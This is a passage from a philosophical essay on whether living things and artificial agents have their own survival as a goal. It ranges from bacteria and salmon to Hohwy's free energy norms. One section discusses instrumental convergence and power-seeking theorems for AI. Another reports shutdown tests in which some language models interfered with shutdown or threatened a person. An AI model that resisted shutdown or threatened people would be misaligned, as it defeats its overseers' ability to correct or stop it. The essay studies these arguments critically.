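Meanwhile, other enzymes slowly adjust the number of methyl groups (small chemical tags) on the receptors until the rate of tumbling returns to normal. The tags therefore record how much sugar there was a few seconds ago. If the receptors now bind more sugar than the tags indicate, the cell keeps swimming, and if they bind less, it tumbles sooner. Where the sugar concentration is the same everywhere, the cell soon tumbles at its usual rate, whatever that concentration is.

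This is real regulation, but what it regulates is less clear. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use and is not attracted to some that it feeds on. Nahas and Sachs, describing McShea's account of goals, treated a compound that attracts the bacterium without feeding it as only a possibility, but Adler's experiments showed that such compounds exist. The bacterium follows signs that usually go with food, even when there is no food.

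Bickhard can say that the bacterium makes a mistake in these cases. Whether he is right depends on whether the bacterium's conditions of existence set a standard for it, which a later section discusses. The experiments show that a bacterium can act in ways that normally help it survive without detecting whether they are helping. *E. coli* also has a receptor that responds to changes in the cell's own energy metabolism. This comes closer to what Di Paolo requires, because the cell then adjusts its swimming to how well it is doing, not just to what is in the water.

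### The simplest proposed case

A bacterium contains thousands of kinds of molecule, so it is hard to see which features matter. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed a much simpler system, the autogen, as a model of how self-maintenance might have begun. It combines two chemical processes, each of which would soon stop if it ran alone.

In one process, a few catalysts (substances that speed up reactions without being used up) help produce one another. On its own, this process would multiply the catalysts until they ran out of nearby raw materials or drifted apart. In the other process, molecules of a certain shape fit together into a closed shell, as the proteins of many viruses do. The shell would stop growing once these molecules ran out.

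If the catalysts also produce shell molecules as a by-product, shells will tend to form where the catalysts are, and some will enclose them. The enclosed catalysts can't drift apart, but they soon stop reacting because no new material gets in. If the shell breaks and there is raw material outside, the reactions start again and make more catalysts and shell molecules, and a shell closes around the catalysts again. If enough of both form, the result may be two autogens.

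The autogen is probably the smallest example of closure of constraints. The catalysts direct the reactions that make the shell, and the shell keeps the catalysts together. However, it fits less well with the claim that self-making systems must keep acting to exist. A closed autogen does nothing until it is damaged, and it may last for a very long time in that state.

The frozen bacteria described at the start are a similar case. Nave writes that an organism without a supply of matter and energy will "irreparably disintegrate", but freezing stops decay as well as repair, so a frozen cell can revive years later. We should therefore understand precariousness as a fact about an organism in its normal conditions. At room temperature, precariousness still distinguishes a bacterium from a control centre, though less sharply than Nave suggests.

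### Can the two approaches be combined?

Many writers have tried to combine enactivism with the free energy principle. Ramstead and colleagues called it "fairly straightforward" to show that a Markov blanket expresses operational closure in statistical terms. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that the two are different kinds of property, because closure concerns which processes sustain which others, while a blanket concerns which variables are statistically independent. They also argue that much of what affects an organism doesn't pass through anything like a sensory state. Weightlessness, for example, thins an astronaut's bones directly rather than through a sensory signal. But they accept that better definitions of "internal" and "external" might meet this challenge.

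They go further and argue that a steady state is incompatible with enactivism. In a steady state, the probabilities of a system's states stay fixed, but on their account an adaptive organism changes the rules by which it behaves. It alters its links to its surroundings, and over a lifetime it may gain and lose whole kinds of behaviour. So a system can't both be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense and stay in a steady state.

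This argument seems unconvincing for simple organisms. When methyl tags build up on a bacterium's receptors, the relation between sugar and tumbling changes, and a model that treats that relation as fixed will be wrong. But a modeller can include the tags as another variable and write unchanging rules for the larger system. The argument is more convincing when nobody could have listed the variables in advance. Nave thinks organisms depend on changes of this kind, so she doubts that any fixed set of equations could describe one.

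Di Paolo and colleagues object to the reply that a whole human life is one very long steady state with many smaller patterns inside it, because this would make everything a person does statistically routine, including learning to drive for the first time. They say that applying the principle only to short periods, as the path-based version does, gives up the claim that the principle is universal and leaves open what happens when one pattern gives way to another. They acknowledge that they have not ruled out a successful future version.

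The most promising way to combine the free energy principle with the enactive approach may be to claim less for the principle. According to Di Paolo and colleagues, Kirchhoff and Froese worry that the principle implies that minds are nearly everywhere, and want to use the enactive requirements to limit it to systems that maintain and regulate themselves. We could then use active inference to describe how such a system finds food or avoids danger. This would be consistent, but closure and adaptivity, rather than the principle, would then separate the organism from the pendulum.

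### Does needing to act make existence the goal?

Nave concludes that only systems with closure of constraints truly have their own existence as the goal of what they do. The best support for this is that closure explains why a system's parts are present. A synthetase takes up room, gives off a little heat and attaches amino acids to their carriers. Only the last effect helps to explain why the cell still contains synthetases, so we can say this is what the enzyme is for without appealing to anyone's interests. A pendulum's return to the vertical doesn't help keep its string and weight in existence, so we have no similar reason to call hanging straight its goal.

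The step from the parts to the whole is harder to justify. Suppose a village baker, miller and farmer each stay in business only because the other two do. Each one's work helps keep their economy going, but it doesn't follow that the economy aims to keep going. Similarly, closure might show that an enzyme has a function in the cell without showing that the cell aims to survive.

A further problem is that something lifeless may have both closure and precariousness. Hinrichs and colleagues describe dusty plasmas, ionised gases containing tiny charged grains. The grains normally repel one another, but a steady flow of charged particles onto them can make them attract at certain distances and form helical strings. The strings channel the flow that holds them together, and they break up at once when the flow stops.

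Hinrichs and colleagues see this as a literal case of closure of constraints in inorganic matter, and think the plasma has the kind of stake in its own existence that Bickhard describes. They do not claim it is alive. If they are right, anyone who thinks closure and precariousness are enough to give a system the goal of continuing to exist has to accept that a string of dust has that goal.

Nave could reply that, as Hinrichs and colleagues acknowledge, laboratory plasmas get their voltage and gas flow from outside equipment. She could add that the grains are as stable as the control centre's wires and that only their arrangement falls apart. Both replies seem fair, but they rely on whether a system makes its own parts, and the plasma doesn't make its grains. Hinrichs and colleagues put more weight on being able to pause a computer simulation but not a plasma. That can't be the decisive difference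 between things with a stake in existing and things without one, because freezing can pause a bacterium too.

Suppose engineers rebuilt the control centre in Nave's example with components that melt unless electricity cools them. Its existence would now depend on its activity, and a long blackout would destroy it. But it would otherwise behave exactly as before, and it would be odd if it had acquired a goal just because the engineers used worse parts. Now suppose it also made its own replacement parts, and cut off power to the city whenever its workshop ran short of electricity. It would be much more natural to say that this version was trying to keep itself going.

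So fragility seems to matter less than production and regulation. The table compares the examples on these points.

| System | Falls apart if its activity stops | Makes the structures that direct its activity | Changes what it does when conditions worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging pendulum | no | no | no |
| Control centre | no | no | yes, to protect the voltage |
| Candle flame | yes | in part | no |
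| Dust helix in plasma | yes | holds its shape, but doesn't make the grains | not shown |
| Autogen | only while open | yes | restarts when broken |
| Bacterium | yes, unless frozen | yes | yes |

Of these systems, only the bacterium clearly does everything in the last two columns. We have some reason to say that a system has survival as its goal if it makes the structures that keep it going and adjusts its behaviour in ways that protect their production. The bacterium meets this condition imperfectly, since it often follows signs of food rather than food itself. The tree of metal beads that De Bari studied repairs itself and moves towards energy, but it doesn't make the beads or the oil.

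Even then, survival would be the bacterium's goal only in the sense of the third of the five claims, and the bacterium wouldn't value it. Nave herself doubts that the bacterium cares whether it survives, because it probably can't consider alternatives or represent itself. She says only that it has something it could, in principle, learn to care about.

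## Survival as a means to reproduction and to other goals

A bacterium regulates itself in ways that normally keep it alive, but some bacteria kill themselves when a virus infects them. The infected cell shuts down its metabolism or makes holes in its membrane before the virus has finished copying itself. The virus would probably have killed the cell anyway, and by dying early the cell stops it from spreading to neighbours, which are often close relatives. Biologists call this abortive infection.

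A cell's machinery for suicide would make no sense if everything in the cell served the cell's survival, but it makes more sense if survival is a means to something else. One such end, suggested by natural selection, is leaving copies of one's genes. An agent with its own goals could value survival as a means to almost any of them, since it can do little about them once it no longer exists. On either explanation, we should expect a cell or agent to give up survival when it stops serving the end.

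Selection acts over generations, so a tendency to die in certain circumstances can spread without any individual choosing it. An agent that preserves itself only because survival is useful can stop within hours if survival is no longer useful. A 70-year-old patient's desire to live another year is consistent with the evolutionary explanation, even if her children grew up long ago. She inherited the desire from ancestors whom it usually helped to reproduce, and it persists after she can no longer have children.

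### Hamilton's rule

Heylighen treats survival, growth and reproduction together as aspects of fitness, and most of the time they do go together, because dead animals don't breed. The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 what happens when they conflict. His rule states that selection favours a costly act towards a relative if

rb > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the actor loses by the act, and b is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of it. The relatedness r is roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same copy of a gene as the actor from a common ancestor. It is 1/2 for a full sibling, 1/4 for a half-sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin.

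Suppose an animal could expect two more offspring if it lived, but could die to save a full sibling that would then have five. Here rb is 2.5, which is greater than c, 2, so selection favours the sacrifice. Counting copies of a rare gene for this behaviour gives the same result. Each of the animal's two lost offspring would have inherited the gene with probability 1/2, so the expected loss is one copy. The sibling carries the gene with probability 1/2 and passes it to each of its five offspring with probability 1/2, so the expected gain is 5 × 1/4, or 1.25 copies. If the animal saved a half-sibling instead, rb would be only 1.25, and selection would favour staying alive.

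The infected bacterium is an extreme case. Its neighbours may be nearly identical to it genetically, so r is close to 1, and the virus was about to kill it anyway, so c is close to zero.

### Salmon, bees and cells

These cases bear on the claim, discussed in different forms in earlier sections, that persistence underlies all adaptive systems. A weak version is obviously true, since an organism has to last long enough to do anything. The stronger version is that all of an organism's adaptations ultimately serve its own persistence.

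Pacific salmon are a problem for the stronger version. They hatch in rivers, grow up at sea and swim back to spawn, usually once. On the way they stop eating, and their digestive organs waste away while their bodies turn muscle and fat into eggs or sperm. They die within days or weeks of spawning. Around 1960 the physiologist O. H. Robertson castrated young kokanee, a freshwater form of sockeye salmon, and some of them lived for years beyond the age at which kokanee normally spawn and die. So the fish die because they mature sexually, not simply because they wear out at that age.

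Some invented figures show how dying after spawning could evolve in salmon. A female that uses all her reserves lays 3,000 eggs and dies. Another lays 2,000, keeps some reserves and has a 5 per cent chance of getting back to sea and returning to lay 2,000 more. Her expected total is 2,100, so the first female does better. If the chance of returning were 60 per cent, the second would expect 3,200 eggs, and selection would favour keeping reserves. Whether selection favours a salmon's survival after spawning therefore depends on how much she could still reproduce.

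A honeybee worker dies for others. The barbs on her sting catch in the skin of a mammal, and when she pulls away she leaves behind the sting, the venom sac and part of her abdomen. The sting goes on pumping venom, and its scent draws other bees to attack. A worker rarely has offspring, so c is close to zero. Relatedness among workers is lower than people often assume. Male bees have only one set of chromosomes, which makes full sisters unusually close, with r = 3/4. But a queen mates with many males. If ten of them father equal numbers of workers, one sister in ten is a full sister and the rest are half-sisters with r = 1/4, for an average of 0.3. Even so, any real benefit to the queens and males that the colony raises will outweigh almost nothing. (The foraging that the colony loses counts against the benefit, but a summer worker lives only about six weeks.)

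The bee's death from stinging is a by-product of a defence that works well for the colony. She can usually sting another insect and fly off, since her barbs don't catch in its hard shell. Even as a by-product, her death shows that selection hasn't shaped all her behaviour to keep her alive.

Cells in our bodies even have machinery whose normal effect is to destroy them. In programmed cell death, or apoptosis, a signal switches on enzymes that cut up the cell's proteins, and the cell shrinks and breaks into small packets that other cells eat. The fingers of a human embryo separate because the cells between them die this way. Many cells with badly damaged DNA also destroy themselves, and those that fail to can become cancers. Since almost all the cells in a body have the same genes, their relatedness, r, is about 1.

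Apoptosis is a problem for accounts of function based on closure of constraints, which hold that a part's function is to help maintain the system that maintains it. The enzymes of apoptosis help destroy the cell that maintains them. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, concludes that such accounts can't give these enzymes a function unless we change the definition so that a trait may serve either the system it belongs to or other systems of the same type.

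A defender might answer that the dying cell maintains the body, and that the body is the relevant system. This is reasonable for the embryo's hand, but it doesn't help with abortive infection, because a bacterium isn't part of a body. Holt's revision covers both cases. But if we accept it, we can no longer infer that a trait helps its owner survive just because the trait has a function. The earlier case for treating survival as the bacterium's goal then needs qualifying, because the cell's organisation usually serves that goal but sometimes overrides it.

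### Daredevils

In the cases so far, relatives gain from the death. Human daredevils are harder to explain because often nobody seems to gain. People have eaten laundry detergent for an online video, or practised yoga on the balcony railing of a tower block. They are under no threat, most people don't behave like this, and the daredevil may never have tried the stunt before. This also makes daredevils hard to reconcile with the free energy principle, according to which organisms keep to familiar and safe states.

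A defender of the free energy principle can explain daredevils in at least three ways. First, a daredevil may be wrong about the danger. Someone who has only watched videos of stunts has seen the excitement and heard the cheering but has never felt the pain. Second, he may be doing the stunt to find something out. A motorcyclist who wonders whether he can clear a canyon will learn most by trying. Third, his dopamine system, which is involved in motivation, may respond weakly to ordinary rewards, so that he needs stronger stimulation than other people, gets used to each level and moves on to something riskier.

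These explanations imply different things about how much he values his life. If he underestimates the danger, he may value his life as much as anyone does. If he needs the thrill and knows the risk, he is giving up some of his chance of survival for something he wants more. Curiosity is the least convincing of the three on its own, because he could safely find out many other things he doesn't know, and we would still have to explain why he wants to know this one.

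Heylighen's account of selection within an organism fits these cases better than a general drive to survive does. He uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors" for internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. An animal that spits out a berry because it tastes bitter avoids being poisoned without needing any idea of poison or death. Organisms have many such mechanisms, which evolved at different times and can conflict. Desires for novelty and the admiration of friends may often have benefited our ancestors, but they can lead someone with a motorcycle to take fatal risks.

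If this is right, selection explains much self-preservation without explaining any general wish to go on existing. Hunger, pain and fear of heights would together keep an animal alive fairly well without such a wish. People clearly have it, but they also understand that they will die, and selection among berry-eaters doesn't explain how they think about that.

### Does something larger persist?

The obvious reply is that we should consider the survival of whatever the individual belongs to, rather than of the individual itself. The salmon dies but its lineage continues, the bee dies for a colony that survives, and the cell dies for the body.

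This works best for the honeybee colony, which keeps its brood at about 35 °C, replaces its workers every few weeks and defends its stores. There is a good case for calling the colony a system that maintains itself, and the worker is then in much the same position as a cell in the embryo's hand. But the original claim was that agents act to keep themselves in existence, and this example shows that one agent, the worker, acts to keep a different one, the colony, in existence.

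The reply is weaker for lineages. A lineage of salmon doesn't regulate anything or repair itself, and selection doesn't even reliably favour traits that help lineages to last. In 1967 Hamilton gave the example of a gene on the Y chromosome that makes its carriers father only sons. Every child of a carrier inherits the gene, whereas an ordinary male passes on his Y chromosome to only half his children, so the gene spreads. As it spreads, females become scarcer, and the population can die out. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies than its rivals in the next generation, even if the lineage eventually dies out as a result.

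We also risk choosing the unit of survival after the fact. Whenever an organism dies doing something adaptive, a gene, family, group or species will probably still be around, and we can say that this was what had to persist. Hamilton's rule is more useful than "the lineage persists" because it makes specific predictions in advance. For example, it predicts sacrifice for full siblings at a benefit that would be too small to favour the same sacrifice for cousins.

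Kiefer (2025) goes further in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, arguing that the essence of agency is not a drive for self-preservation at any cost, at least if we define the self narrowly. In his view, life's basic tendency is towards movement and variation, measured as entropy, and each organism is a temporary form of this tendency. He compares a rigid attachment to one's own form to cancer. He accepts that much of what living things do maintains their forms, but thinks this is less fundamental.

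The bee and the infected bacterium support the negative part of this. Both are agents in the sense used here, and neither preserves itself under all circumstances. The positive part has the same problem as the second law, because a tendency towards entropy can't by itself explain why a patient eats rather than starves. Kiefer fairly answers that the structure of the organism constrains the tendency. But then it is the structure that explains why the patient eats, and that structure evolved because it kept the patient's ancestors alive and breeding.

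A person may still care about a wider self. Many parents would die for a child, and some would say that part of them goes on. But a parent who dies this way has not persisted in the sense used here, and has shown that they value something else more than persisting.

### Why most goals need the agent to be there

Outside biology, the best-known argument for survival as a means comes from discussions of artificial intelligence. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that a capable agent would try to keep itself running whatever its final goal was, because continuing to exist, like having resources and knowledge, is useful for nearly any goal. Bostrom calls these convergent instrumental goals, meaning that reaching them would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) repeats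 a standard joke, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and calls self-preservation perhaps the most obvious of these goals.

The argument applies even to agents that don't fear death and didn't evolve, but it has exceptions. A machine whose only goal is to be switched off has no use for survival, and one whose only goal was to deliver the coffee may have no further use for it after the delivery. It therefore matters what "most goals" means, and Bostrom doesn't say in his definition how to count them.

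Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows an optimal policy, one that earns as much reward as possible. Being switched off is a terminal state, from which the agent can't reach any other.

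Suppose an agent can choose between three final outcomes, A, B and C, if it stays on, but gets a fourth outcome, D, if it lets someone switch it off. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw the values it assigns to the four outcomes independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the right choice three times in four, even though none of the goals includes survival.

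We can get the same result without assuming any probabilities. Any four different values, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. D gets the highest value in six of these, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. For every assignment that favours switching off, we can swap D's value with that of A, B or C and get one that favours staying on.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, meaning that we can match each member of the second with a member of the first by swapping states. Then, whatever reward function we start with, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first set as favour the second. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, without its usual score. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops in one final configuration. A player who stays alive can still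 reach thousands of others, so most reward functions favour not dying at once, even though most of them have nothing to do with the usual score.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers optimal agents in fully observable environments with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to less idealised agents, but haven't proved it. The results about long-run outcomes also assume that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cared only about the next step would have no tendency to stay on. In the small case, it would compare one "on" state with one "off" state, and each would be better half the time.

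The counting also gives every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't match real goals, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward bad kinds of power-seeking.

The advantage of staying on also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. The world continues after an agent is switched off, and the agent may care what happens in it. We could distinguish being off with the room tidy, off with the room on fire, and off with a better machine in charge. If the agent can choose between these, being switched off offers three outcomes, as many as staying on, and the advantage disappears.

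An agent with more options isn't always better placed. Turner and colleagues define a state's power, roughly, as the best value the agent can achieve from it, averaged over many reward functions. If values are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a state with one outcome has a power of 1/2, a state with a choice of two has 2/3, and a state with a choice of three has 3/4. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of the reward functions.

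### Gallow's objection

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, begins by distinguishing what is useful for an agent to have from what is rational for it to pursue. People often confuse the two. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he says, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take a long time and he would probably fail. Similarly, an extra year would serve most of the patient's aims, but the treatment might take up so much of that year that she would do better without it.

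He then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. He assigns a value to every complete way the world might turn out, independently of the others and with no outcome favoured in advance. In a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts with different expected consequences. So we shouldn't expect better than even odds that she will choose what promotes her survival.

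This is consistent with the three-in-four result because the decisions are different. In the earlier version, staying on had an advantage because the agent could later pick the best of A, B and C. Suppose instead that staying on led to A, B or C by chance, each with probability one third. Its expected value would be the average of three draws. If the distribution is symmetrical, that average is as likely to be below the value of D as above it.

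Gallow does find that randomly chosen desires favour acts that allow more choices later. He denies that this is a bias towards survival, although the two can overlap. If a machine had to choose between a thousand years in sealed storage, where it could do nothing, and a useful but dangerous expedition, a preference for more choices would favour the expedition. But the same preference will usually favour staying on over immediate shutdown, so Gallow and Turner are closer on that decision than their conclusions suggest.

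He also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain outcome and each of two others is an even gamble between two outcomes. If the outcomes' values are drawn at random from a bell curve, the certain act is best about 37 per cent of the time, rather than a third, because a gamble's value is the average of two outcomes and so tends to be less extreme. This bias could favour being switched off as easily as staying on, depending on which is more predictable.

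His remaining bias, towards keeping one's present desires, also affects the value of survival. If an agent expects its goals to change completely, its survival does little for its current goals, because its future self will pursue different ones. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

We can't infer much about a particular agent from either set of odds, because nobody's desires are random in this way. Someone who wants a tidy garden, for example, will value most tidy gardens more than most untidy ones, and will probably want it to be tidy next month as well. If nobody else will do the work, being alive next month is useful to her. The argument from usefulness is strong for goals that take time and depend on the agent's own efforts, and weak for goals that somebody else could finish.

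### Heylighen's doubts, and tests of AI systems

Heylighen rejects the convergence argument for a different reason. He thinks no intelligent agent could run on one fixed goal that determined all its choices, because it would have to work through an impossible number of plans. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, a machine would need an endless list that included rust, termites and meteorites. He thinks intelligence depends instead on many competing values that determine what is relevant, and that large language models learn such values from human writing and have no drive of their own to preserve themselves. This is a good argument against the possibility of an agent that plans for everything, but an agent doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to notice that someone is about to switch it off.

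Since 2025, researchers have tested language models by giving them a task and letting them discover that someone plans to shut them down or replace them. Some models interfered with the shutdown, or threatened the person responsible in an invented office scenario, while others complied. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The main uncertainty is why some models resisted. A model may block a shutdown to finish its task, because it misjudges which instruction takes priority, or because it is continuing a familiar kind of story from its training text. Only in the first case would survival be a means to a goal, and none of these explanations would show that the model values existing for its own sake.

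### Keeping options open in order to survive

For Turner's agent, survival is useful because it keeps options open. In *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue the reverse, that mortality gives an agent a drive to keep its options open. They set two conditions, taken from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. The agent must be part of its environment, so that events can damage its senses, its limbs or the process by which it decides, and it must drift towards terminal states unless it spends energy to avoid them.

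Such an agent needs to correct whatever is going wrong now, but it can't foresee everything that might go wrong later. It can prepare by increasing its empowerment, a measure of how much its actions influence its future states. Empowerment is zero in a terminal state, where every action has the same result. An agent may give some up for a while, as animals do when they sleep, or store it for later, as people do when they save money that may one day pay for an operation.

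The proposal explains why a mortal agent that tends to preserve itself would also value freedom of action, but not why it preserves itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues instead assume a fundamental drive to persist, citing Spinoza. A machine that was wearing out and didn't care would meet both their conditions and have no use for options. They present their paper as a research programme and plan to study its claims in simulations.

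They also suggest that care for others may be partly a way to extend this striving beyond one's own death, by helping others to meet their needs. They accept that an agent can also gain empowerment by forcing another to serve it. The suggestion is worth testing as an explanation of why caring evolved or might emerge, but it seems wrong about what many carers want, since they would want their children to do well even if this did nothing to extend their own striving.

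### Categorical desires

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the human version of the argument from usefulness in a 1973 essay on immortality. He distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive from those that aren't. The patient wants good pain relief only if she will be alive to feel the pain, so this desire gives her no reason to go on living. Her desire to finish her book doesn't assume that she will be alive, and it helps to settle whether she wants to be. Williams called desires like this categorical.

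For some categorical desires, survival is an ordinary means. If a woman only wants her book to exist, she needs to live until it is done or find someone else to write the last chapter. For other categorical desires, survival is part of what she wants. If she wants to meet her grandchild, she can't arrange for someone else to do it. Her desire is therefore more closely connected to survival than fetching coffee is for a machine, which could send another machine.

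Williams expected such desires to run out eventually. His example is Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek. She has taken a drug that prolongs life and has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has happened to her, and she is bored and cold. After thinking about it, she refuses to take the drug again, as both explanations predict, and she dies.

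Some people want to go on living even when survival serves none of their other goals. A patient may have finished her book, met her grandchild and said her goodbyes, and still want another year without being able to say what for. Williams can count this as one more categorical desire, the bare desire to be alive. But then survival serves no further end, so she can't want it for its usefulness. Natural selection can still explain why she has the desire.

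## Whether the conditions of existence set norms

Swimming into acid is bad for a bacterium, and this seems true whether or not the bacterium can want anything. In 1991 the philosopher Daniel Dennett described how such facts might have begun. He wrote that when something appears that can put off its own dissolution, however crudely, it "brings with it into the world its 'good'". Events are then favourable, unfavourable or neutral from its point of view. Dennett adds that reasons existed for such creatures before any of them could recognise one.

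If he is right, a thing is subject to norms, meaning standards it can meet or fail to meet, just by existing in a certain way. His remark doesn't explain how this happens, but there are two proposed explanations, one based on the free energy principle and the other on the organisation of living bodies.

### Hohwy's argument

Hohwy set out the argument from the free energy principle in 2021. It starts from a puzzle about meaning that philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an animal's brain goes into a certain state whenever the animal sees a dog, and one evening it goes into the same state when the animal sees a sheep. We want to call this a mistake, but the state may always have meant "dog or sheep", in which case the animal is right.

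Everything the animal has done fits both interpretations. By studying the causes in its brain, we can learn what it would do if it met a sheep, but not what it should do. A teacher could label the animals, but the animal would then have to interpret the labels, which raises the same question.

The puzzle also applies to bodily regulation. Suppose a woman's brain expects a resting heart rate of 60 to 100 beats a minute, and her heart then races at 150. Something must make this a departure from what her brain expected, rather than a sign that it expected "60 to 100, or 150" all along.

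Hohwy's solution is that the difference between "would" and "should" comes with existence itself. We can set out his reasoning in five steps:

1. For a self-organising system, to exist is to keep returning to a limited set of states, and so to avoid surprising ones.
2. The system avoids surprise by lowering its variational free energy, which also brings its internal states close to the results of exact Bayesian inference.
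3. Bayes' rule is a norm. It fixes how much weight to give to evidence and to prior belief, and anyone who gives too much to either breaks it.
4. Minimising free energy is not a further rule that the system has to follow, because it is the same thing as existing.
5. What the system would do and what it should do therefore both reduce to the fact that it exists.

The claim that minimising free energy is the same as existing is meant to stop a regress. If "minimise free energy" were an ordinary rule, we could ask what makes the system follow it rather than some odd variant, just as we asked about dogs and sheep. Hohwy thinks there is nothing further to ask. He compares this with Wittgenstein's remark, "This is simply what I do," about the point where justifications run out.

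A norm must allow for mistakes, and Hohwy allows for them by requiring only that free energy fall on average over time. Suppose exact inference from what an animal can see at dusk gives a 0.8 probability of a sheep, but the animal's internal state encodes 0.3 for a sheep and 0.7 for a dog. Its free energy is 0.58 nats higher than it would be under exact inference. If the internal state later settles on the correct probabilities, the excess disappears. Until then, the animal is mistaken by the Bayesian standard, although it conforms to that standard in the long run.

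Hohwy denies that systems minimise surprise in order to survive. That claim would assume that they know their goal from the start, whereas he wants to explain how a system can infer its own goals. It would also make avoiding surprise a means to survival, perhaps an evolved one, so we could imagine a self-organising system that existed without it. On his analysis we can't, because existing consists in avoiding surprise. His argument therefore derives a norm from existence, but that norm is not "stay in existence".

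### What the norm governs

The norm Hohwy derives is about inference. Suppose the cancer patient initially thinks the treatment is as likely to work for her as not. She then has a blood test that is positive for 80 per cent of the people the treatment helps and 40 per cent of those it doesn't. If her result is positive, Bayes' rule requires her to raise the probability to two-thirds. It requires the same of another patient with the same starting belief and result who doesn't want the extra year. Neither patient breaks the rule by wanting or not wanting to live.

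Hohwy can reply that active inference treats preferences as prior beliefs, so the norm seems to apply to action too. A system that expects to be warm and finds itself cold can make its observations match its expectation by putting on a coat. But Bayes' rule governs how to revise a prior belief, not which one to start with, so putting on a coat is correct only for a system that already expects to be warm. The animal in the earlier example expected to be cold, and it minimised its expected free energy by staying where it would freeze.

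Hohwy concludes that anyone who wants to explain how a system can learn without a teacher has good reason to adopt the free energy principle. He doesn't claim to have shown that existing is worthwhile, so the objection applies only to someone who borrows his argument to defend the wish to survive.

### Does a dissolving system break the norm?

If existing and following the norm are the same thing, nothing can exist and permanently break the norm. A bacterium that dissolves in acid seems to have stopped following it, but the bacterium complied on average while it lasted, and the analysis no longer applies to it once it is gone. Ordinary norms are different, because someone can break the speed limit every day and still be a driver.

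Hohwy's best answer is that the violation occurs while the bacterium is dissolving. It still exists then, and its free energy is rising, which he counts as error. However, only one part of free energy, the gap between the system's internal states and exact inference, concerns Bayes' rule. A woman who correctly concludes from her symptoms that she will die tonight is in a highly improbable state for a living human being, but there may be nothing wrong with her reasoning.

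Conversely, in some of the systems that Biehl and colleagues constructed, the gap never closes, so the system can go on avoiding surprising states while its "beliefs" remain badly wrong. Since a system can follow Bayes' rule while dying and break it while persisting, it is hard to maintain that following the rule is the same thing as existing. Hohwy could also require the gap to shrink, which he does describe as part of minimising free energy, but a system doesn't meet that extra condition merely by existing.

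The argument probably doesn't solve the disjunction problem either. Whether the animal is mistaken at dusk depends on the model we use to assess its inference, and under the free energy principle that model comes from the states the animal is usually in. If it took sheep for dogs every evening, that would be part of what is usual for it. Hohwy allows that a system could have a genuine concept of "dog or sheep" if the concept helped it to minimise free energy, but we would still need a way to tell which concept this animal has. The same problem arises for a woman whose heart races several times a week. Her doctor may call this a disorder, but it isn't clear that the principle gives any grounds for doing so.

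### Is a pendulum bound too?

Returning to less surprising states is not enough to create a norm. A pendulum does this after someone pushes it to one side, but that does not mean it ought to return.

Hohwy mostly leaves aside which systems his argument covers, but he suggests restricting it to systems that can model the consequences of their possible actions and choose between those actions on that basis. A mechanical device whose repertoire a designer has fixed in advance can't do this.

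The restriction excludes the pendulum, but it probably also excludes bacteria, even though Dennett had simple replicators in mind. It would also make planning, rather than persistence, the source of the norms. A pebble and a person can both persist for 80 years, but only the person would come under norms, because only the person plans. One could instead accept that the pendulum is under a norm, but a "should" weak enough to apply to a pendulum would tell us very little about why anyone should value survival.

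### Why a heart ought to pump

The organisational argument starts from the parts of living bodies. A heart that quivers instead of pumping has failed at something, though it obeys the laws of physics just as a healthy one does. Many philosophers explain this failure by history, saying that the heart's function is to pump because natural selection favoured past hearts for pumping. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object that this makes a heart's function depend only on its ancestry and not on what the heart does for the body now.

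They base functions on the body's present organisation instead. The heart pumps blood, the blood keeps the body alive, and the body maintains the heart. Such a system must behave in certain ways to continue existing, so they conclude that the conditions of its existence are the norms of its activity. This is more relevant to survival than Hohwy's norm, because on this account the heart ought to do whatever helps keep the body going.

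On their account, a part has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

- it contributes to maintaining the system's organisation;
- that organisation produces and maintains the part;
- the system produces several structures that contribute in different ways.

The requirement that parts contribute differently excludes candle flames, whose molecules all combine to produce a single pattern. It would also exclude a catalyst that only copied itself. If some of the copies began to produce a membrane that kept raw materials nearby, the catalysts and the membrane would contribute differently, and both would have functions. Oxygen helps maintain the body, but the body doesn't produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful rather than functional. A failing heart is dysfunctional because the body still maintains it but it no longer does its part in maintaining the body.

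Not every function is necessary for survival, since people can live without sight. Mossio and colleagues answer that going blind would end a person's particular way of maintaining herself, which they call a regime. She would have to find other ways to get food and move around.

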